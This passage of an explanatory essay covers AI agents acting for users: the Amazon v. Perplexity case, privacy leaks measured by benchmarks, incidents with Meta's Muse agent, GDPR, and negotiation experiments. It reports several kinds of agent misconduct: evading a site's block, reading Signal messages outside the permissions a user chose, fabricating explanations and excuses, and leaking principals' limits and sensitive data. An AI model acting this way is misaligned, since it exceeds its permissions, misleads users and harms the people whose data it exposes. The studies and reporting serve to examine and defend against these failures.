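These schemes overlap, and a merchant could combine a Visa signature with an AP2 mandate. There is little demand for them yet, since agents still seldom reach a checkout page. They all depend on the merchant's cooperation, and some merchants don't want agents.

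### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 a US federal appeals court considered for the first time whether an AI agent's maker breaks anti-hacking law when users send the agent to a site that has refused it. The case involves Amazon and the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The browser itself then contacts Amazon, as any browser would.

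According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter in October and sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law.

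On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge held Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and, according to Search Engine Journal, required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that 2016 decision, the appeals court held a service liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had objected.

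Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the court paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that a further stay on 30 March kept it on hold for the duration of the appeal.

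**The appeal.** On 4 August three judges vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They considered an agent a tool, so someone else had to be accessing the computer. The definition of "whoever" quoted in the opinion also includes companies, so the agent's status as a tool could not by itself clear Perplexity. The decisive fact was that the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user was the one with access. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

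The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading of the statute could make people criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had not deferred to the district court's findings of fact or applied an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

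**The amended complaint.** After the case returned to the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon relies on contract law in the new complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends heavily on how Comet works, so correcting the account of how it works could reopen the question of access.

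None of these rulings is a final judgment. The appeals court found that Perplexity had accessed nothing, so it did not need to decide whether a user's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. The opinion, quoted at length in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), is limited to the CFAA's concept of access and the facts of this case. It leaves other claims open, and the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The result might well be different for an agent such as ChatGPT Agent, whose browser runs on its operator's servers.

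### Whose permission should count?

Amazon's case is partly about security. In its cease-and-desist letter (Amazon (2025)), Amazon objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also argued that Perplexity interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage the risk by hiding the agent. Amazon complained of worse service as well, since Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

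Perplexity answered that when a person visits Amazon with Comet, Perplexity no more accesses Amazon than Apple does when someone visits with its browser, Safari. Even if it did have access, Perplexity argued, the account holders had authorised it to reach their own information. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* sets out both arguments. Perplexity also told the public that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes another brief, which the institute filed with the American Civil Liberties Union against Amazon's broad reading of the law.

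The comparisons with Safari and delivery apps both fail. Unlike Safari, Comet's agent chooses what to click, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. A delivery app connects a restaurant with people who may never have dealt with it, whereas Amazon's customers already have accounts and contracts with Amazon. The security complaint is stronger, but it is also the easiest to fix. Amazon could offer agents limited tokens so that shoppers wouldn't have to trust them with passwords. Amazon would then lose its best reason for refusing agents, but would still have its commercial reason.

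Contract law may give Amazon much of what the CFAA didn't. Ropes & Gray point to *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. But Amazon's terms most directly bind its customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's post how the ruling affects Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could sue them. If sites enforce such terms aggressively, people could accidentally incur serious liability unless they check every site's rules before visiting. Site owners do need some power to keep out hostile software, but Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

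Amazon has continued to block agents. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The US rulings don't bind European courts, but Ana could easily run into the same practical problem. The travel platform could turn her assistant away even though her signed permission proves that the assistant acts for her.

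### Identification and anonymity

An identifier that helps people seek redress for an agent's misbehaviour can also be used to keep out a competitor. Perplexity, for example, refused to label its agent. A label would have helped Amazon trace misbehaviour, but it would also have let Amazon exclude the agent.

The case for identifying agents is strongest when they make commitments. If an assistant books twenty hospital appointments and keeps one, an identifier lets the hospital suspend only that assistant. Without one, the hospital might block all automated visits, including those for patients who depend on an assistant because they can't use the booking page. Identification also helps Ana, who can complain about a hotel's agent only if she can find out whose it is.

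But a permanent identifier that follows Ana's assistant from the hospital to the pharmacy to the hotel would let all three combine what they know. The hotel could infer that she is ill. Which data they should share, if any, depends on privacy norms. Signed requests also expose some people more than others. A large company's key covers millions of users and reveals little about any of them, but if Ana runs her own assistant and signs with a key on her own domain, the signature identifies her household. People with home-made or little-known assistants are also the most likely to be missing from a registry, and a public hospital can't reasonably turn them away for that.

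Several techniques reduce the conflict. The assistant can use a different identifier with each service, so that the hospital recognises it on the next visit but can't match its records with the hotel's. With Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards from 2024, an issuer checks that a user is legitimate and signs a token without seeing its final form. The hospital can verify the signature, but the token doesn't reveal who received it, even if the hospital and the issuer combine their records. A site could use such tokens to limit each holder's visits, but it couldn't trace an abuser. To make tracing possible, some trusted party has to hold the link between pseudonym and person and release it under defined conditions, such as a court order. Holding that link makes the party a target for thieves and governments.

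How much identification an agent should provide therefore depends on what it is doing. Looking up a train timetable requires none, and an anonymous token is enough to limit the load on the service. Changing an appointment requires proof that the assistant acts for Ana. When the assistant pays for a hotel room, the payment provider has to know who Ana is. The hotel mostly needs assurance that it will be paid and, under many countries' rules, the name of the guest.

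Anonymity may also fail to protect an agent from being blocked. Constantin reports Amazon's claim that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon blocked it. A site may recognise an unlabelled agent by its behaviour and block it, leaving the user with neither access nor any record that would help in a complaint.

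## Deciding which personal data an agent may pass on

Ana has let her assistant read her mail and calendar, which it needs to arrange the trip. An access token can enforce that permission, but it doesn't control what the assistant repeats afterwards. Once the referral letter is in the text the model is working from, the hotel's agent may be able to get its contents by asking a friendly question. No permission check takes place, because the assistant isn't opening anything new.

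Whether an agent may share personal data therefore has to depend on who receives it and why. Ana would be annoyed if the assistant withheld the letter from the hospital, and far more annoyed if it sent the letter to the hotel.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who study this problem use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, explains that a violation occurs when a flow breaks the norms of its setting, "not merely when sensitive text is transmitted".

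Each flow has five elements: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms of transmission. The terms are the conditions under which the information passes, such as medical confidentiality or the subject's consent. Changing a single element can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, it is proper for the assistant to send Ana's referral letter to the hospital in confidence. Sending the letter to the hotel instead would be a violation, and so would sending it to the hospital on terms that allow the hospital to sell it to an advertiser. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data that a patient may properly give a physician but not a bank's loan officer.

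Applied to Ana's errand, the theory gives each recipient a short list.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it should not learn from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Ana's identity, the referral letter, the days she is free | Where she is staying, what she paid |
| Travel platform | Her name, the route, the dates, a way to charge her | The referral letter, the rest of her calendar, the €400 cap |
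| Hotel | The guest's name, the night, assurance of payment | The appointment, the train booking, the €400 cap |

Sending only what a task requires is called data minimisation. It can't hide everything, since a hotel beside a hospital can guess why someone books a single weekday night. The lists also need exceptions. If Ana can't climb stairs, her agent should tell the hotel that she needs a step-free room, but not what her diagnosis is.

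The theory depends on norms, and some of these don't exist yet. Patients and hotels have long dealt with each other, but no custom has settled what one person's assistant may tell another's. Researchers who build a test have to write the norms themselves, so a "violation" in their results means that an agent departed from the researchers' judgement. Few people would dispute that leaking a diagnosis is a violation, but they might well disagree about whether the travel platform needs Ana's phone number.

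### How often agents say too much

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) finds that most leaks occur on steps where the agent completes its task but tells the recipients more than they are authorised to know. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a human-resources employee asks an agent using GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, to send an update on a job candidate with information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it in the message to the hiring manager, who doesn't need it.

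Sharing between several users' agents is harder still. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that exchange data between users, finds that no configuration tested achieves acceptable privacy. Dividing up the data or changing how agents remember it moved the violations elsewhere without removing them. The benchmark runs each task separately, so it misses cases in which an agent legitimately learns something in one task and repeats it in the next.

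What a leak costs the principal is clearest in bargaining, where the other side can use the information at once. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench around this. An agent negotiates for a simulated principal over matters such as a refund, a hospital bill or the sale of a bicycle. The benchmark has 252 situations, and each runs seven times with the counterparty using a different tactic, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The agent begins with several things it could give away:

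- the worst terms the principal would accept, called the reservation value;
- a memory that mixes facts about the task with sensitive ones (5.3 on average), such as a diagnosis or an account balance;
- documents, some of which it may share only after asking the principal.

In 47% of the situations, the instructions explicitly forbid the agent to mention one tempting fact.

The agent has up to ten turns, and on each it writes a message and can take one action, such as making an offer, sharing a document or asking the principal. The counterparty is a fixed program that writes its messages from templates. If the agent reveals the reservation value, the program offers exactly that and won't change its offer. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the program holds back at least half of the possible gain. To detect leaks of sensitive facts, Liu gave each fact a distinctive string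 and searched the agent's messages for it, ignoring any string that the counterparty had written first.

Because the program always reacts in the same way, Liu could measure the effect of a single sentence. A careful rule-based agent, ordinary software with no language model, captured on average 0.70 of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit (the reservation value) and changed nothing else, the figure fell to zero. Liu also made two language models include the sentence. They lost about 0.3 of the available gain in cases where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't already revealed the limit.

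Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 of the scenarios. In the table, "faithful success" means the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing anything confidential.

| Agent | Faithful success | Disclosed a sensitive fact | Disclosed the limit | Gave in to a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
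| Careful rule-based agent | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 7% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 9% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 33% | 44% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 29% | 80% | 56% |

The last column covers only the scenarios in which the counterparty invents a reason to ask for something. In one, it asked for the last four digits of the account holder's Social Security number "for security". Gemma-4-31B, the second-best model overall, supplied them, although the negotiation didn't require it. Counterparties also extracted data by hiding instructions in their messages, but that is an attack on the agent and needs other defences.

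Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the principal's limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. They mostly stayed within the limit when accepting terms but didn't keep it secret. A principal who saw only the finished deals would miss the disclosure. In 48% of all agreements, the models broke at least one duty to the principal.

These rates don't apply directly to the assistant on Ana's phone. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, Liu turned extended reasoning off or kept it low, and none of the leading commercial models took part. The counterparty is also harsher than present language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. However, the true disclosure rate is probably higher, because searching for a secret's exact string misses paraphrases. The GPT-6 Astra example in *AgentCIScope* suggests that better models still overshare, though one example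 can't show how often.

### Filtering the data and asking for discretion

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be discreet. Liu tried this on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, by adding a checklist of the agent's duties, but it made no significant difference to faithful success. A stricter prompting method from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but it also reduced the share of episodes in which the model reached a deal from 59% to 26%. A guard written in ordinary code stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it checked the agent's actions but not its messages.

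An instruction to be discreet leaves the secret in the same text as the counterparty's questions, and the model has to make the right decision every time someone asks. Filtering removes the secret before the conversation starts. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in a design called AirGapAgent. For Ana's hotel room it would work roughly like this:

1. A first model sees Ana's data and the task, "book a room for Tuesday night". It has no contact with the hotel.
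2. It selects the fields that the task requires: her name, the night and a payment token.
3. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the hotel's agent.
4. If the hotel's agent asks why Ana is travelling, the second model has no answer to give. Any request for more data goes to Ana.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent against a counterparty that misrepresents the situation to make private data seem relevant. A single such message reduced the share of data protected by an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. Gemini Ultra is now an old model, but the defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement during the conversation, so the result should stay relevant longer than most.

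A yes-or-no choice for each field is often too crude. To agree on a date, the hospital has to know something about Ana's calendar, but not that she sees a lawyer on Monday. In a 2025 paper, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues describe "firewalls" for networks of agents. One firewall converts personal data to the level of detail that a task allows, so the calendar might become a list of free mornings. Another turns the counterparty's free text into a restricted format, which leaves little room for a persuasive story. The system derives its rules from earlier conversations, and the researchers tested it on travel planning.

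Filters make mistakes too. The first model might remove the fact that Ana needs a step-free room, or let the referral letter through to the hotel. Filtering also can't protect a secret that the agent has to use. An agent that bargains over a price, for example, has to stay within Ana's limit without revealing it. One option is to keep the limit in ordinary software that tells the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. Another is to check every outgoing message for the limit, although a search for the exact number would miss "she could stretch to a bit under two hundred".

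Asking Ana whenever the filter is unsure would be safest if she considered each question properly. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worried about users approving requests by reflex. Meta's agent therefore asks about sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

### Muse and the people in its users' messages

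That agent, Muse, is the largest test so far of what happens when ordinary people give an agent broad access to their data. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026, and it had passed 10 million downloads by November. It can read mail, use a browser, remember what its user mentions and work while the app is closed.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes substantial protections. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud, which no other user's agent can reach. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and it checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Meta also says it doesn't share users' conversations with its advertising systems. But Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* points out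 that Meta trains its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

Most of these measures protect the user from outsiders but do less for the people who write to the user. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which draws on Muse's internal instructions, reports that every hour the agent updates pages about its user and the people mentioned in chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met each person, what they have disagreed about, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Many of these people have never used Muse. Meta didn't dispute the findings, but said Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share".

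The user makes that choice, but the information is about the friend. A friend who emails Ana about a divorce expects her to read the message and perhaps mention it to her brother, but doesn't expect software to file it under "tensions" in a company's cloud. The same information now has a new recipient and new terms. The user also has less control than it seems. Muse can "forget" something on request, but the original message may remain in the chat, and according to TIME, Muse is instructed not to mention this.

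Outsiders have found two further problems. One was in Muse's feature for sharing a chat through a web link. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) relays research by the security firm Claroc. When someone opened a shared link, its full address entered a searchable dataset of visited addresses. The researchers found more than 6,800 of these links with one query, and some led to loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents. Each user had meant to share a chat with a particular person, but in practice anyone could read it. Meta said it had turned the feature off.

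The other case concerns Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, though she didn't recall giving it access. Reuters, Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, then asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it read them from the notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. Both times it bypassed the Connector, Meta's tool for choosing which apps Muse may use, and relied on permissions from its initial setup. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

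Signal's encryption protects a message between phones, but not from an app that can read the recipient's screen. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. An employee had found notification access switched on by default, but Meta's spokesperson said that Android users have to opt in (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). Even if Meta is right, a user who allows notifications at setup may not realise that this includes the text of encrypted messages. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so they showed that it can but didn't measure how often it does so unprompted.

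### Disputed reports about Muse

**Messages on a Mac.** In September Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, accused Meta's AI agent Muse of reading the private chats in Apple's Messages app on his Mac without permission. Aten said he had declined to connect Messages and later found the connection enabled (Heer, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, 2026). Meta denied the accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said Muse can read Messages only if the user has turned on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens nearly all files to an app. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, added that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's protection. But Aten reported that Full Disk Access was off at the time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信*, 2026).

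In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) describes checking part of Meta's explanation by adding code to an ordinary Mac app to open the Messages database. The Mac blocked this without Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through another app that had the access, a warning appeared that Aten would have noticed. Muse's own first account of how it got the messages was no help, because the agent had made it up.

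Reece's test supports Meta's account of the database, but it doesn't cover screenshots and accessibility tools, which Muse used to read Signal in the Reuters test in November. If Aten allowed those during setup, he and Meta could both be right about Full Disk Access. This is conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why Aten found the Messages connection enabled.

On 2 October, Apple announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, but it did not settle which personal data an agent may pass on. In its statement, reproduced in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026), Apple warned that such access can also compromise the privacy of "the people users are communicating with".

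**Bank balances.** Another Meta employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added two bank balances that weren't his. He feared they belonged to somebody else. Colleagues reported messages about orders they hadn't placed and a childcare request they hadn't made. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts that push Muse to start conversations, saying it seemed to respond by inventing things. Ma treats the hallucinations as confirmed, but Reuters could not establish whether the data were real. No balance leaked if Muse invented them, but if they were real, Muse had failed to keep users' data separate, which would be far more serious than one person's agent oversharing. Employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, so the fault may never have reached ordinary users.

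Matt Robb, a seller on Facebook Marketplace, posted screenshots in which Meta's AI agent Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup. He said he hadn't realised that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) notes that Muse may have been acting on authority it already had. A buyer who collects an item does need the address, so under contextual integrity the fault probably lies in the terms on which Muse shared it, since Robb had not yet knowingly agreed to the visit.

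### What data-protection law asks

If Ana lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) legally requires much of this. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. The hospital, the travel platform and the hotel are each controllers of their own records. Ana isn't bound by the regulation, because it exempts what people do for purely personal purposes. That exemption doesn't cover the company that provides her assistant. The company is clearly a controller when it uses her mail for its own purposes, such as training a model.

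A controller must collect personal data for specified purposes, limit the data to what those purposes require, and not reuse them in incompatible ways. These duties apply again each time the data are passed on. If an assistant tells a hotel about its user's hospital appointment, the hotel needs its own legal ground to store that fact, and the grounds are narrow because the appointment counts as health data.

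Consent has to be specific and informed. Ana's agreement to let the assistant read her mail probably doesn't give it permission to tell a hotel about her illness. She also can't consent for her brother, whose messages are in the same mailbox. A company that builds a profile of him needs a different legal ground and normally has to inform him. Muse launched only in the United States, but this question would become pressing for Meta if it offered the same feature in Europe.

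Two parties that decide together why and how to use personal data are **joint controllers** and share responsibility for it. They must agree how to divide their duties, and Ana can exercise her rights against either. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its pages was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, the assistant's maker and the travel platform could be joint controllers of the data passing through a connection they designed together. It is much less clear that the ruling covers two agents that meet once on the open web and exchange a few messages.

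The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a similar law, published its early views on agentic AI in January 2026. It considers organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. The risks it lists include uncertainty over who is a controller and who is a processor, and purposes so broad that they cover anything a general-purpose agent might do. A company would struggle to defend "helping with your life" as a purpose for reading Ana's mail. "Arranging the hospital visit on 14 April" is much easier to defend and specific enough for a filter to work out which data the hotel needs.

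## Bargaining through agents

A filter can keep Ana's €400 cap from the hotel, but it can't get her a good deal. She has paid for a room on Thursday and needs one on Tuesday. If the hotel would swap the nights for as little as €10, and a room elsewhere would cost her €180, any fee between those figures leaves both sides better off. Her assistant has to find a fee in that range without knowing the hotel's minimum, and should settle nearer €10 than €180.

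The assistant could fail Ana in three ways. It could misunderstand what she wants, for instance by bargaining for a swap when she would rather have a refund. It could understand what she wants but negotiate a poor deal, such as a swap for €150. Or it could serve someone else's interests, perhaps because its maker earns a commission from another hotel. All three failures would look much the same to Ana, because she would pay too much for a room each time. But the first calls for better questions about what she wants, the second for a better negotiator, and the third for a different relationship with the assistant's maker.

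People were trading through software agents long before language models. In the 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory had about 200 people trade for six hours through agents in a modified version of a system called Kasbah. A seller chose an asking price, a lowest price and a curve for moving from one to the other. Kasbah agents couldn't misread their principals' wishes, which they received as numbers, but they also couldn't argue that a bicycle was worth less because it needed repairs.

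### A marketplace in an office

Language models can make that argument, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which they did. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for one agent per person. Each agent had $100 to spend. Its principal later received that amount as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

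The agents met on Slack, the office's messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human could step in or approve a purchase. In one exchange, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it played the part by wiping away tears as it bargained.

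The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met and handed over the goods. Their fairness ratings averaged around 4, the balanced midpoint of a seven-point scale whose two ends stood for deals that shortchanged one side or the other, and 46% told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can run a friendly flea market. But the traders were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents and were spending its money. They were also trading with colleagues, and one told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". The median price across all the experiment's markets was $12. No professional seller took part, and a professional would have good reason to study the agents' weaknesses. Even in this setting, an agent arranging for someone to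 spend a day with a dog made up an excuse, blaming its slow reply on moving house. A similar false claim about a bike's brakes could undo a sale or injure the buyer.

### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, all based on the same interviews. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know about the difference until they had completed a survey. The 186 real deals came from one of the all-Opus markets, and the other three markets existed only for the study, so nobody paid more or earned less because of Haiku.

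Random assignment separates the effect of the model from the effect of having better things to sell. The table shows what changed when a person had Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
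| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 37.8% |

The price effects are roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05. Individual items varied much more. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while Opus asked $60 for the same stone and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling.

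If a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $30, a sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $15, and the price determines how they split it. Deals averaged $18.63 when both sides had Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer.

| Buyer's agent | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (plain average) | $18.63 | $3.63 | $11.37 | $15 |
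| Haiku (plain average) | $24.18 | $9.18 | $5.82 | $15 |
| Haiku (same-item estimate) | $21.08 | $6.08 | $8.92 | $15 |

In the last row, which adds the same-item difference of $2.45 to the first price, the buyer with the weaker agent loses about a fifth of the gain to the seller. The plain averages put this loss at almost half, but they overstate it because they cover different sets of items.

A missed sale would cost the pair the whole $15, so the two extra deals that Opus made per person could matter more than its better prices. But it's unclear how much those deals added to the market as a whole. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, it raises its own count without adding to total sales.

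The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but a group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest real preference for Opus. It isn't surprising that few people noticed, since someone whose broken bike sells for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer.

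Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. If better instructions do help, people with cheap assistants could get better deals without paying for a stronger model.

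### Finding out what someone wants

In Project Deal, Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that such a short interview had captured his taste so well. But the agent hadn't learned what he already owned, which it also needed to know to buy sensibly.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of error in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent try to trade the book for one they would like better. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the company could compare the agent's ranking with theirs.

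The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would get half right. An agent with this record picks the wrong one of two books about 39% of the time. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and it may be. But the score counts every pair equally, although confusing someone's first and tenth choices does much more harm than confusing their seventh and eighth.

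The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions. But a better model is only a partial remedy, because no negotiator can act on a preference that its principal never mentioned.

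Sometimes the principal hasn't formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences as well as ask about them. In two of its sample conversations with simulated shoppers, GPT-5.2 found the right product after 20 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked eight and didn't find it. Two conversations can't establish how many questions are enough, and a person arranging a hospital visit won't answer 20 for every purchase. The useful questions are about choices that are expensive to reverse. If Ana's assistant had asked how much she would pay for a room she could cancel, she might have thought about whether the appointment could be rescheduled.

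### Choosing among many sellers

Buying a used bike from a colleague involves little searching, but in a larger market the agent first has to find the sellers. This is where agents could save people the most trouble. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) points out that businesses don't list every possible arrangement on their websites, and that people rarely find it worth phoning round to ask. Two agents can have that conversation using almost no time or money. Ana's assistant could ask thirty hotels whether they have a step-free room, let guests arrive after midnight and would move a booking if the hospital changed the date.

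Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market to test how well this works. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want empanadas, a particular drink and free parking. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, sends messages to promising businesses, receives order proposals and pays for one. It starts without information on which businesses can meet the request or what they would charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

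The leading models of 2025 came close to the best total outcome for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A hotel that answers within a second would get Ana's booking ahead of a better one that takes a minute to check its rooms. Hotels would therefore invest in speed, and some would send an offer before they had read the request properly.

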